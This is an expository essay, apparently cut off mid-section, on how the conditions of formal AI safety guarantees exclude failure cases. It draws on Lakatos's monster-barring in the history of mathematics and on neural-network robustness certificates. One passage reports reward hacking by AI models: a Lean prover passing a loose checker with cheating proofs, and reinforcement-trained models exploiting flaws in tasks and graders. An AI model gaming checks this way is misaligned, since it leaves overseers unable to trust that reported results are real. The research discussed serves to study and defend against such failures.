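# Pathological cases excluded by formal safety guarantees for learned systems

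## What a formal guarantee says and how its conditions can exclude cases

A formal safety guarantee for a learned AI system is a mathematical theorem that the system has some desirable property whenever certain conditions hold. A learned system is a function that turns an input (a photograph, a sentence, a robot's sensor readings) into an output (a label, a reply, a motor command). Programmers choose the function's general form, and a training procedure sets its parameters, which can number in the billions, by adjusting them repeatedly until the outputs score well on examples or in trials. Nobody can read the finished function line by line, as one might read an ordinary program, and work out what it will do with a new input.

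Testing, the usual remedy, covers only the inputs that somebody tried. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) note that users got around ChatGPT's safety measures within a day of its release, despite several months of detailed evaluation. They propose an approach with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A specification states formally which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification, or a bound on the probability of a violation. Either result holds only relative to the world model. The definition requires that model to include every future effect that bears on the specification, but the proof cannot confirm that it does.

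### The general form

Most guarantees fit one template:

For every case x that satisfies conditions C, property P holds.

Many guarantees are probabilistic, so P holds "with probability at least 1 − δ", where δ is a small number such as 0.01. The theorem implies nothing about a case outside C, where P might hold or fail. This is not a defect in the theorem, since all theorems have conditions. If no case satisfies C, the theorem is true but worthless, and mathematicians call it vacuous.

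A proof about a system on paper also has to reach the machine in the world. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, separate the two for cyber-physical systems, meaning computers that control physical equipment. An abstract guarantee concerns a model of the system, together with its training data and other material from the design stage. An operational guarantee concerns the real machine in its real environment. Their rule for passing from one to the other is:

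(the model meets the abstract guarantee) and (the assumptions hold) ⇒ (the machine meets the operational guarantee)

The proof establishes only the first bracket. The second is a claim about the world that someone has to check, for instance that the data the system receives in use follow the same distribution as its training data.

### The main kinds of guarantee

A local robustness certificate proves that a network's output for a single input stays the same under a defined set of changes, such as every alteration of a photograph up to a certain size. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, write this as ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε ⇒ F(x) = F(x′), where ‖x − x′‖ is the size of the change and ε is the largest size the certificate covers. A global certificate applies the same condition to every pair of inputs, but allows the network to abstain near the border between two labels.

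Learning bounds limit how far a system's average error on new cases can exceed its average error on the training examples. The standard condition is that the examples are i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed), meaning that each is drawn separately from the same distribution as the new cases.

Other theorems concern systems trained on a proxy reward, a measurable score that stands in for what people want. The score often comes from a reward model, a second network trained to predict human judgements. The theorems relate gains in the score to gains in real value, often under a limit on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model has moved from its starting point.

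For agents that learn by acting, the central quantity is regret, which is the reward an agent loses compared with a reference policy. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A typical regret bound shows that total regret grows more slowly than time, so the average regret per step shrinks towards zero.

In a debate protocol, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge with less computing power or knowledge than they do. Theorems about these protocols identify classes of questions on which the honest side has a winning strategy.

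Verified software comes with a proof that it meets its specification on every input the specification allows. A second program checks each step of the proof.

### "For every", "with high probability" and "on average"

Small differences in wording change what a guarantee covers. Suppose a hospital with 100 patients trains a network to set each patient's dose of a drug. The training records are chosen at random, so training produces one of 100 possible networks, all equally likely. Network 1 gives patient 1 an overdose of 50 milligrams and gives every other patient exactly the right dose. Network 2 does the same with patient 2, and so on up to network 100.

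| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| For every patient, with probability 0.99 over the training, the dose is safe | True |
| With probability 0.99 over the training, the dose is safe for every patient | False: the probability is 0 |
| Whichever network results, a patient picked at random gets a safe dose with probability 0.99 | True |
| The dose is wrong by only 0.5 milligrams on average | True |

The top two claims use nearly the same words in a different order. In the true one, the patient is fixed before training begins, and 99 of the 100 possible networks treat that patient correctly. The other is false because it must hold even when someone chooses the patient after looking at the finished network, and that person can always choose the one the network overdoses. The average also doesn't show how the excess dose is spread across patients. It would be the same if every patient got half a milligram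 too much, which might harm nobody.

Li and colleagues recommend that authors spell out both layers of chance, in the form

Pr_D [ Pr_Ω [property holds] ≥ 1 − α ] ≥ 1 − δ

where D is the collection of the training data and Ω is whatever chance enters while the system runs. The hospital satisfies this formula with α = 0.01 and δ = 0, which looks excellent, and every one of its networks still overdoses somebody. A bare claim of "99 per cent safe" would not even reveal which of the two chances it refers to.

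*Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), which records a workshop of the US National Science Foundation, describes strengths and limits of both worst-case and probabilistic guarantees. Worst-case guarantees cover every case, but they are hard to prove for large systems and still depend on assumptions about the environment. Probabilistic guarantees are more feasible for complex systems, but they can miss rare events and depend on assumptions about the distribution of inputs.

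### Three ways a case disappears

Sometimes a guarantee depends on a condition that nobody states. For example, a proof that a robot never hits a wall depends on accurate sensors, but the paper containing the proof does not mention sensors.

Sometimes the paper states the condition, but people leave it out when they quote the result. For example, a theorem might show that a drone stays in its corridor if it starts within a metre of the centre line, but the brochure omits the starting condition.

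The condition that excludes a case is sometimes in a definition. For example, a theorem may cover "every policy" when an earlier definition limits policies to functions of the current observation, so the theorem doesn't cover agents that also act on memory.

A survey by Li and colleagues gives some evidence of how often conditions go unstated. They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers published from 2014 to 2024. Assumptions about the mathematical model made up 53.8 per cent of the labels they assigned, and assumptions about sensing and perception only 8.5 per cent, although a controller's safety often depends on what it can perceive. Explicit assumptions about neural networks were also rare, even in areas where networks are common. The survey counts stated assumptions, which are not quite the same as the assumptions the proofs needed. The researchers acknowledge that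 page limits may explain some of the gaps, and that they may have put some assumptions of other kinds under their broad modelling label.

The same survey found many safety and robustness results that hold only from certain starting states, and it warns that users may mistake them for global results. Cullen and colleagues worry similarly about the word "guaranteed" in work on robustness certificates. Someone who deploys a "certifiably robust" model may see no need for other security measures, even though the certificate covers only one family of changes and usually excludes others, such as rotating the image.

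A condition inside a definition is probably the hardest to notice, because the theorem is still stated for "every" case. Computer-checked proofs only partly help. Lean is a programming language for mathematics, and its core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if each step follows. This prevents an author from using an unstated assumption, but it doesn't show that the formal statement means what people take it to mean. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) audited five collections of Lean problems used to test AI provers, along with their variants. Their automatic checkers raised 4,833 findings, 398 of them with a machine-checked certificate that something was wrong. Many of the variants overlap, so the total is not an error rate. Some of the faults came from definitions. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0,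 and dividing by zero gives zero. A formula can therefore look exactly like the one in a textbook but mean something else. In one problem, the hypotheses contradicted each other, which made the theorem vacuous and its proof trivial.

*AutoAssumption* (2026) uses a language model to break algorithms for machine-learning systems into formal assumptions. It reports that a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what people in the field mean, and that some assumptions, such as how the graphics processor is structured, can stay implicit even then.

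### Who or what picks the cases

Engineers routinely exclude cases. A bridge designer assumes a maximum wind speed and accepts a small chance that a storm will exceed it. This works because the weather does not depend on where the bridge is weak, so the excluded cases stay rare.

An adversary can deliberately cause a failure that would rarely happen by accident. In *Programming Satan's Computer*, Anderson and Needham contrast guarding against accidents, which they call programming Murphy's computer, with guarding against an opponent who can alter messages at will. They compare the second task to programming a machine whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". In one of their examples, a large British bank stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip but did not link it to the account number. A scratch on the strip would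 hardly ever turn one valid account number into another. But a thief with a card-encoding machine put another customer's account number on his own card, typed his own PIN and withdrew the money, then taught others to do the same.

Adversaries also invalidate calculations of how reliable backups are. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two components each fail independently with probability 1/n, both fail together with probability 1/n². Attacks violate the independence condition because, as *Schneider on Security* explains, whatever compromised one copy of a system would likely compromise the other copies as well.

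Optimised selection, in which a search or training procedure keeps whatever scores highest, falls between chance and malice. *Optimization Amplifies* (Garrabrant, 2018) gives a calculation that assumes no adversary. A number drawn from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) has about a 0.003 per cent chance, or one in 32,000, of exceeding 4. The chance that the largest of n such numbers exceeds 4 is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance for a single draw. For a million draws, this is within one part in a trillion of certainty. A theorem that excludes values above 4 therefore describes a single draw well but is useless for describing the largest of a million.

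Something similar happened in the training of a model that writes Lean proofs. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) reports that the model's pass rate on the training problems surged at around the 80th step. The checker made sure that the syntax was valid and that the target theorem had not changed, but it left the rest of the file open to editing, and cheating proofs were getting through. The developers had to write a stricter checker. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gave identical tasks to DeepSeek-V3 and a sibling model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had gone through additional reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such failures, DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in the tasks at a rate of 0.6 per cent and DeepSeek-R1-Zero at 13.9 per cent. The benchmark's developers call the comparison strong evidence that this kind of training is associated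 with more cheating. The survey calls it suggestive, which seems more accurate for a single pair of models.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues hold that provers trained by reinforcement learning "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward". *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) suggests a narrower claim. The researchers trained a small language model against AI graders with known flaws. The model exploited a flaw only if it already produced the exploiting answer occasionally and the grader accepted it. Multiplying how often the model produced the answer by how often the grader accepted it identified the flaw exploited first in all 12 main runs in which the model exploited any. In control runs, where the researchers had not planted such answers in the model beforehand, it exploited nothing within 300 steps. These were short runs with a small model, and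 a longer or broader search would presumably reach rarer answers. Still, optimised selection differs from adversarial selection because training moves towards high-scoring cases within reach of its search, while an adversary can choose the worst case anywhere.

The essay *where does adversarial pressure come from* argues that a safety assumption fails only by being false, and that these systems exist to learn what is true and what is false, so a false assumption becomes more dangerous as they get better at it. This answers the sceptic who expects a method that works 99 per cent of the time to keep doing so because a training algorithm has no ill will and does not study a safety measure to defeat it, unlike attackers in computer security, who adapt. *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment* (adamShimi, 2022) adds that strong optimisation makes improbable states of the world probable and works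 through side channels that the model of the situation left out. In computer security, for example, attackers have read secrets from a chip's power consumption.

The essay's answer falls slightly short of proving its claim. A system could represent the fact that an assumption is false without causing harm, because harm also requires that acting on the fact raise the system's score or serve something else it pursues. But excluded cases with high scores are easy to find, as the Lean checker showed, and for those cases the sceptic's 99 per cent is not stable.

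### What counts as pathological

From here on, a pathological case is an object or situation that the informal claim covers, that makes the claim false, and that the theorem's conditions rule out. Such a case need not be strange or rare, though the word "pathological" may suggest otherwise.

Some pathological cases never arise. Garrabrant mentions the number 82,000, whose digits are all 0s and 1s in bases 2, 3, 4 and 5. As of 2018, nobody had found a number above 1 with this property in bases 2 through 6, or proved that none exists, though a rough probability argument makes one very unlikely. A system that failed only on such a number would worry no one. Optimisation can make improbable cases likely, but as a reader of the essay pointed out, even a very intelligent adversary could not produce the number if it does not exist.

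Other pathological cases are typical. A guarantee that requires the data in use to follow the same distribution as the training data excludes every deployment in which conditions drift. Dalrymple and colleagues think developers should assume such drift will happen, partly because powerful AI will itself create unprecedented situations. If they are right, the guarantee covers only unusual deployments. The temptation to dismiss pathological cases as freaks and define them away is much older than machine learning, and the philosopher of mathematics Imre Lakatos named this practice monster-barring.

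## How mathematicians have dealt with counterexamples

Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, studies monster-barring through a formula about polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces, such as cubes and pyramids. In 1750 the mathematician Leonhard Euler noticed that

V − E + F = 2

where V is the number of corners (vertices), E the number of edges and F the number of faces. A cube has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Euler checked prisms, pyramids and other families of solids, found no exception, and concluded that the formula held for every polyhedron.

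Lakatos tells what happened next as a conversation between a teacher and pupils named after Greek letters. The pupils mostly repeat what real mathematicians wrote in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and the footnotes give the originals. The work came out as four papers in 1963 and 1964, and as a book in 1976, two years after Lakatos died.

### Cauchy's proof

The teacher presents Augustin-Louis Cauchy's 1811 proof, published in 1813. The proof involves imagining that the polyhedron is hollow and its surface is thin rubber.

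1. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat on a board. The edges may bend, but only F changes, falling by one. It is now enough to show that V − E + F = 1 for the flat network.
2. Draw diagonals across the faces until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same.
3. Take the triangles away one at a time. Each removal takes away either one face and one edge, or one face, two edges and one vertex. The total stays the same either way. The last triangle has 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, which completes the proof.

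For the cube, vertices minus edges plus faces equals 1 both after the flattening (8 − 12 + 5) and after the diagonals are drawn (8 − 17 + 10).

Each step of the proof depends on a lemma, a smaller claim that could itself be false. One pupil attacks the third step by taking a triangle from the middle of the network, which removes a face but no edges or vertices, and so changes the total. The cube therefore refutes the lemma, even though it obeys the formula. Lakatos calls a case a local counterexample if it refutes a step of the proof and a global counterexample if it refutes the conjecture itself, and some cases are both.

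The teacher's first repair is to remove only triangles on the boundary. This fails too, because removing them in a badly chosen order can split the network in two. The proof needs a safe order, and Cauchy thought it obvious that one always exists. Lakatos credits Reichardt with the first proof of this, in 1941.

### Solids that break the formula

The global counterexamples did more damage.

| Solid | V − E + F | Step that fails |
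|---|---|---|
| Cube with a cubic hollow inside | 16 − 24 + 12 = 4 | Flattening |
| Two tetrahedra (triangular pyramids) sharing one edge | 6 − 11 + 8 = 3 | Flattening |
| Picture frame with mitred corners | 16 − 32 + 16 = 0 | Flattening |
| Small stellated dodecahedron | 12 − 30 + 12 = −6 | Flattening |
| Small cube standing in the middle of a larger cube's top face | 16 − 24 + 11 = 3 | Drawing diagonals |
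| Cylinder | 0 − 2 + 3 = 1 | No stated step |

The small stellated dodecahedron is a spiky solid whose 12 faces are five-pointed stars that pass through one another. Kepler described it in 1619, long before Euler's formula.

The hollow cube came from real crystals, though it may look like a logician's invention. Simon Lhuilier got the idea in about 1812 from a friend's mineral collection, where a clear crystal had an opaque one inside it. Twenty years later Hessel made the same discovery independently, from cubes of lead sulphide enclosed in calcium fluoride.

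### Monster-barring and its alternatives

One pupil wants to abandon the conjecture at the first global counterexample, a response Lakatos calls surrender. The teacher refuses, arguing that a proof can be worth studying even if it fails to prove what its author intended.

A pupil called Delta goes to the other extreme and rejects the counterexamples. Delta says that a polyhedron is a surface, not a solid, so the hollow cube is really two polyhedra, one inside the other. When the joined tetrahedra come up, Delta adds that exactly two faces must meet at each edge. To exclude the picture frame, Delta requires that through every point in space there be some plane that cuts the polyhedron in a single polygon. This method, called monster-barring, saves a theorem by redefining its terms so that a counterexample no longer counts. Lakatos took the rule about planes from E. de Jonquières, who proposed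 it in 1890 to exclude solids with tunnels.

Another pupil, Alpha, sarcastically suggests defining a polyhedron as a system of polygons for which V − E + F = 2. The theorem would then have no counterexamples because it would be true by definition. Ludwig Schläfli had come close to this in 1852, when he denied that the small stellated dodecahedron was a genuine polyhedron because it did not satisfy the formula. After milder redefinitions, too, the theorem still refers to "all polyhedra" but covers fewer solids.

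Exception-barring accepts the counterexamples as genuine and restricts the formula to a narrower domain thought to be safe. One way is to list the exceptions, such as polyhedra with cavities or tunnels, and claim the formula for all others. Lhuilier made such a list, and his editor, Gergonne, thought it was probably complete. It did not include the joined tetrahedra, which Hessel found twenty years later. Legendre chose a much narrower domain, convex polyhedra, which have no dents or holes. The formula does hold for them, but the restriction also excludes many other solids that obey it, such as an L-shaped block, for which 12 − 18 + 8 = 2. The restriction also has little to do with Cauchy's proof, which never uses convexity, so it doesn't explain why the formula fails for the picture frame but holds for the L-shaped block.

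In monster-adjustment, the mathematician redescribes the counterexample so that it becomes an ordinary example. The visible surface of the small stellated dodecahedron consists of 60 triangles, with 90 edges and 32 vertices, and 32 − 90 + 60 = 2, as Euler's formula requires. Louis Poinsot had pointed out in 1809 that the formula fails for this solid, but in 1858 he wrote that it holds for all polyhedra, including star-shaped ones, apparently because he had switched to counting triangles. Matthiessen went further in 1863 and claimed to rescue every exception by finding "hidden" edges and faces. Both the triangle count and the star count are correct. The only reason to prefer the triangles here is that they save the formula, and they obscure the property that interested Kepler, that all the solid's faces are identical regular stars.

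### Putting the broken step into the theorem

Lakatos prefers lemma-incorporation, which means finding the step of the proof that a counterexample breaks and making that step a condition of the theorem. The picture frame cannot be stretched flat after a face is removed, so the teacher restricts the theorem to "simple" polyhedra, defined as those that can be stretched flat in this way. This condition comes from the proof, and it also excludes the hollow cube, the joined tetrahedra and the stellated dodecahedron.

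Alpha then produces the small cube on top of the larger one. It can be flattened, but its total is 3. The second step fails because the top face of the larger cube is a ring around the smaller cube, and a single diagonal across a ring does not cut it into two pieces. The teacher adds a second condition, that any diagonal must divide its face in two.

Ring-shaped faces also occur on maps. In a popular book from 1960, Hugo Steinhaus stated the formula for a globe divided into countries and said that it held whatever the political situation. Lakatos offers San Marino as a counterexample, because it lies entirely inside Italy and so makes Italy a ring.

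The cylinder causes a different problem because it refutes the theorem without refuting any stated lemma, which makes it a global counterexample but not a local one. It has three faces (top, bottom and curved side), two circular edges and no vertices, so its total is 1. Once the bottom is gone, the rest stretches flat. The cylinder also meets the condition on diagonals, but only vacuously, since a diagonal joins two vertices and the cylinder has none. Cauchy's proof had relied on a hidden lemma, the unstated assumption that diagonals can cut every face into triangles.

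Alpha, who had mocked monster-barring, first resorts to it by calling the cylinder a joke. Another pupil, Gamma, suggests adding any condition that the cylinder fails. A third, Lambda, objects that "all polyhedra have at least 17 edges" would then qualify. That condition would also exclude the cube. The new condition has to come from the proof; otherwise lemma-incorporation is no better than listing exceptions.

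Even well-chosen conditions can exclude too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) gives the example of a cube with a square hole drilled through it, so that two of its faces are rings. This solid satisfies Euler's formula, since its vertices minus its edges plus its faces is 16 − 24 + 10 = 2, but a theorem that excludes solids with tunnels leaves it out.

The alternative is to look for a broader theorem. Başkent (2012), in *A Formal Approach to Lakatosian Heuristics*, gives the general formula

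V − E + F = 2 − 2g

where g is the number of tunnels in the surface. It applies to a closed surface in one piece whose faces have no holes. The mitred picture frame has g = 1, which gives 0. The small stellated dodecahedron, with its stars treated as faces that don't really meet where they cross, is a surface with g = 4, which gives −6. The hollow cube has two separate surfaces, each contributing 2. Three of the old monsters are now routine examples.

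### Cauchy's theorem about sums

Lakatos's second case concerns infinite sums of functions. A function is continuous if small enough changes in x produce only small changes in its value, so its graph has no jumps. According to *A two-track tour of Cauchy's Cours* (2021), Cauchy published a theorem in 1821 that seems to mean that whenever a series of continuous functions converges, its sum is continuous too.

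In 1826 Niels Henrik Abel remarked that the theorem "suffers exceptions" and gave the series

sin x − ½ sin 2x + ⅓ sin 3x − …

Every term of the series is continuous. Between −π and π the sum is x/2, so it approaches π/2 as x approaches π from below. At π every term is zero, so the sum is zero and its graph jumps. Abel's own remedy was exception-barring. According to Lakatos, he restricted himself to power series, which are sums of multiples of 1, x, x² and so on, and did not look for the faulty step in Cauchy's proof.

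That step is easiest to see in modern notation. Let s(x) be the full sum and sₙ(x) the sum of the first n terms. To show that s is continuous, we need s(x + h) − s(x) to be small when h is small. It equals

[s(x + h) − sₙ(x + h)] + [sₙ(x + h) − sₙ(x)] + [sₙ(x) − s(x)]

The outer brackets are small if n is large enough, because the series converges. The middle bracket is small if h is small enough, because a finite sum of continuous functions is continuous. But *Cauchy sum theorem*, an article on the online mathematics wiki nLab, points out that the n needed for the outer brackets depends on h, and the h needed for the middle one depends on n, so there may be no pair that works for both. In Abel's series, for example, the first n terms fall short of the full sum by about 0.62 at the point π − 1/n when n is large. However many terms we add, they still fall well short at some point close to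 the jump.

Philipp von Seidel found the hidden lemma in 1847. The proof needs one value of n to work for every x at once, a condition that mathematicians now call uniform convergence. Compare:

- Convergence: for every x and every ε > 0, there is an N such that |sₙ(x) − s(x)| < ε for all n ≥ N.
- Uniform convergence: for every ε > 0, there is an N such that, for every x, |sₙ(x) − s(x)| < ε for all n ≥ N.

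The words are nearly the same, but their order differs, as it did in the claims about hospital patients. With uniform convergence we can choose n first and then h, and Cauchy's argument works. Lakatos thinks Seidel was probably the first to state the rule behind lemma-incorporation, which is to find the lemma that a global counterexample refutes and make it a condition of the theorem. The book's first appendix, *Appendix 1* (2012) in the publisher's online edition, therefore dates the method's discovery to the 1840s.

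The repaired theorem, like the repaired polyhedron theorem, leaves out some cases where the conclusion is true. For example, the partial sums sₙ(x) = nx/(1 + n²x²) converge at every x to the zero function, which is continuous. But the nth partial sum equals ½ at x = 1/n, so the convergence is not uniform.

### From monsters to ordinary objects

Uniform convergence also helped produce a new set of monsters. In 1872 Karl Weierstrass presented the function

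W(x) = cos πx + a cos bπx + a² cos b²πx + …

where a is between 0 and 1, and b is an odd whole number large enough that ab exceeds 1 + 3π/2. The terms shrink at least as fast as the powers of a, whatever x is, so the series converges uniformly and W is continuous. But W has no derivative anywhere. However closely you zoom in on the graph, it never settles into a straight line with a definite slope. Many mathematicians had assumed that a continuous function must have a slope except at isolated points.

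Charles Hermite wrote in 1893 that he turned away in horror from the "lamentable plague of functions which have no derivatives". Henri Poincaré complained in 1908 that mathematicians had once invented functions for practical purposes but now invented them to expose flaws in their predecessors' reasoning. He conceded, however, that from the point of view of logic the strange functions were the general case.

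In 1931, Stefan Banach and Stefan Mazurkiewicz proved that, in a standard technical sense, a typical continuous function has no derivative anywhere. Such functions also have practical uses. Excluding them as pathological would have ruled out the usual mathematical model of Brownian motion, the jittering of a small particle in a fluid, because in that model the particle's path has no derivative at any time, with probability 1.

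### Objections to Lakatos

Some historians reject the story of Cauchy's mistake. In 1853 Cauchy restated the theorem, now requiring that the condition for convergence hold "always". He discussed an example much like Abel's, without naming Abel, and explained why it did not contradict the new version. On the traditional reading, Cauchy's "always" added the requirement of uniform convergence.

*A Burgessian critique of nominalistic tendencies in contemporary mathematics and its historiography* (2011) offers a different explanation. On this reading, Cauchy's number line contained infinitesimals, which are smaller than every ordinary positive number but not zero, and his theorem required the series to converge at points involving these as well. One such point is 1/n where n is infinitely large, and the supposed counterexample fails to converge there. The dispute is therefore over which points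 Cauchy had in mind in 1821. If he already included the infinitesimal ones, Abel misread the theorem, and the series is not a counterexample to it.

The evidence for 1821 is thin. *Cauchy's continuum* (2011) agrees that infinitesimals were involved, but describes the 1853 version as a strengthened hypothesis, which suggests that the original was weaker. *Ten Misconceptions from the History of Analysis and Their Debunking* (2012) argues mainly about 1853. The modern definition of uniform convergence uses two variables, x and n, whereas Cauchy's condition uses only one, which works only if x can take values infinitely close to an ordinary number. Abraham Robinson, who made infinitesimals rigorous in the 1960s, showed that the theorem is correct if one adds either uniform convergence or equicontinuity, which makes the choice of h independent of n. But *Historical infinitesimalists and modern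 historiography of infinitesimals* (2022) notes that this assumes the 1821 version required convergence only at ordinary points. Lakatos also came to favour a reading with infinitesimals in a later paper, *Cauchy and the Continuum*.

Convergence at ordinary points is not enough, whichever reading of Cauchy's 1853 paper is right. The readings differ in how they classify the paper. It might have incorporated a missing lemma, or it might only have spelled out what the theorem had meant all along. Every monster-barrer makes the second claim, but it is sometimes true.

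Critics have also complained about how freely Lakatos handles history. Başkent quotes Koetsier's verdict that the book contains a "highly counterfactual rational reconstruction". Lakatos was open about some of this. His imaginary pupils suspect three lemmas immediately, but he says in a footnote that such analysis came decades later, and that for a long time mathematicians hushed up the counterexamples, dismissed them as monsters or listed them as exceptions. Less excusably, the book contains an invented quotation from Galileo, which a footnote says Lakatos was unable to trace. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends the general approach on the grounds that one can describe how people ought to have reasoned without pretending that they did. This seems fair for the four categories, because de Jonquières, Lhuilier, Matthiessen and Seidel really did respond in these ways. Their responses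 are much weaker evidence that mathematics usually moves from worse responses to better ones.

The logician Solomon Feferman doubted that the pattern fits mathematics as a whole. Many theorems have no such history. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, for instance, has met no exceptions in over two thousand years. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that some details are peculiar to polyhedra but the general patterns are not, and points to the Cauchy case. That makes only two cases, however. The examples better support the more modest claim of Lakatos's teacher, that proofs reshape theorems mainly in young, growing theories, where the basic concepts are still unsettled.

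### When a narrower definition is the right one

Monster-barring can be useful, though Lakatos is rather hard on it. Some mathematicians counted 1 as a prime number into the twentieth century. But if 1 is prime, 6 can be written as 2 × 3, 1 × 2 × 3, 1 × 1 × 2 × 3 and so on, so it is no longer true that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way, apart from their order. Mathematicians saved the theorem by defining primes to exclude 1. Hardly anyone regrets this monster-barring, because the same definition makes many other theorems simpler.

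Some of Delta's restrictions were useful. In 1865, August Möbius introduced the rule that exactly two faces meet at each edge, to exclude the joined tetrahedra, and modern textbooks still use it. The rule is part of what makes a collection of polygons a surface, and surfaces have a large and useful theory. Lakatos complains that the textbooks define a polyhedron without mentioning the monsters that led to the definition, so students don't know why it is so cumbersome.

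Bertrand Russell discovered that unrestricted talk of sets leads to contradictions: the set of all sets that do not contain themselves contains itself if and only if it does not. His theory of types avoids such paradoxes by declaring self-referential statements meaningless. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Lakatos regarded this as monster-barring turned into an axiom. This is a harder case, though, because a contradiction can't be left in place as an interesting exception, so some restriction was necessary. But the theory proved too restrictive for ordinary mathematics, and Russell had to loosen it by adding another axiom, which was far from self-evident.

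A narrower definition is reasonable when it is useful for more than saving the theorem and when people who rely on the theorem know what the definition excludes. The modern definition of a prime easily meets both conditions, but de Jonquières's rule about planes does not, because its only purpose was to exclude the picture frame. Lakatos suspects that the rule also excludes some dented polyhedra that obey the formula.

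### The stages of proofs and refutations

Başkent sets out Lakatos's method as seven stages, which amount to the following:

1. Someone makes a conjecture.
2. Someone offers a rough proof, which breaks the conjecture into lemmas.
3. Global counterexamples appear.
4. Mathematicians go back to the proof and find the lemma that the counterexamples refute, which may have been hidden. They make it a condition of the theorem.
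5. They check whether the proofs of other theorems use the same lemma.
6. They recheck the accepted consequences of the original conjecture, now that it has been refuted.
7. They study the counterexamples in their own right, which can open up new fields.

Stage 6 is easy to forget, because the consequences of a conjecture may have become familiar facts by the time it fails. One consequence of Euler's formula was that there are only five regular polyhedra. Suppose every face has p edges and q edges meet at every vertex. Each edge borders two faces and joins two vertices, so pF = 2E and qV = 2E. Substituting these into V − E + F = 2 gives

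1/p + 1/q = ½ + 1/E

The left side must therefore be greater than ½. Since p and q are at least 3, only five pairs qualify, one for each Platonic solid. But the small stellated dodecahedron is also regular, since its faces are identical regular stars that meet in the same way at every vertex. It has p = 5 and q = 5, which makes the left side only ⅖. The derivation misses it because the formula is false for this solid. The count of five is correct only for convex polyhedra, and including star-shaped ones raises it to nine.

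## Robustness certificates and the changes they do not cover

Researchers have repeatedly found counterexamples to claims that a neural network tolerates small changes to its input. In 2013 and 2014, two research groups independently found that an attacker could make a trained classifier fail by altering its input, sometimes too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example. Random noise rarely causes these failures unless it is large, but an attacker needs little computation to find a change that does. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), researchers would usually propose a defence and show that it stopped the known attacks, and then a stronger or better-tuned attack would weaken it.

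A robustness certificate avoids this cycle because it covers every change up to a certain size, including changes nobody has tried. It guarantees that the network predicts the same class for every input within distance ε of the original, a set called the ball of radius ε. A digital image is a list of numbers, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255. The L∞ distance between two images is the largest change to any single number. The L2 distance is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Within an L2 radius of 1, an attacker could change one number by the full 255 steps, or 100 numbers by 25 steps each.

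### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation proves the claim by working out the range of values that each part of the network can take. Consider a single artificial neuron that computes

y = 2a − 3b + 0.5

and suppose the sign of y decides the class. At a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, y is 0.9. Now let each input vary by up to ε = 0.1:

- a lies between 0.4 and 0.6, so 2a lies between 0.8 and 1.2.
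- b lies between 0.1 and 0.3, so −3b lies between −0.9 and −0.3.
- y therefore lies between 0.8 − 0.9 + 0.5 = 0.4 and 1.2 − 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.4.

The whole range is positive, which certifies the sign. With ε = 0.2, the same calculation gives a range from −0.1 to 1.9, so there is no certificate. In this case the sign can actually change, since a = 0.3 and b = 0.4 give −0.1.

For a full network, the method repeats the calculation layer by layer, and the ranges can become wider than the true ones. Suppose one layer copies a into two neurons, u and v, and the next layer computes u − v + 0.1. The output is always 0.1. But if a can lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, the method lets u and v vary separately and finds a range from −0.1 to 0.3. The network gets no certificate, although nothing can change its answer. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation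 for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, acknowledged that the bounds can be weak on ordinary networks, but showed that suitable training adapts a network so that the bounds become tight. The method is sound, apart from rounding errors, but it misses some true claims. Exact methods miss none, but the problem they solve is NP-complete for standard networks, and they become impractical for large ones.

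Another approach limits how fast the output can change. In the example above, moving both inputs by ε changes y by at most 5ε, so the sign is safe for any ε below 0.9/5 = 0.18. The 5 is a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how much a function can magnify a change in its input. Engineers can build a whole network with a known constant L, usually 1. The certified L2 radius is then the winning class's lead over the runner-up, divided by L√2. Without a known constant, a large lead does not guarantee a large safe radius. Brau and colleagues show an ordinary network that has a lead of 10.2 on one image but loses it within a distance of about 0.07. In the same comparison, a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24.

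### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works with any classifier, because it never looks inside. It adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the classifier on each and returns the most common answer. The certificate applies to this new "smoothed" classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the most common answer has probability at least p, where p is above ½, then no change smaller than

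R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

in L2 distance can alter the smoothed answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal function. It gives the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normally distributed number stays below with probability p. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R = 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16.

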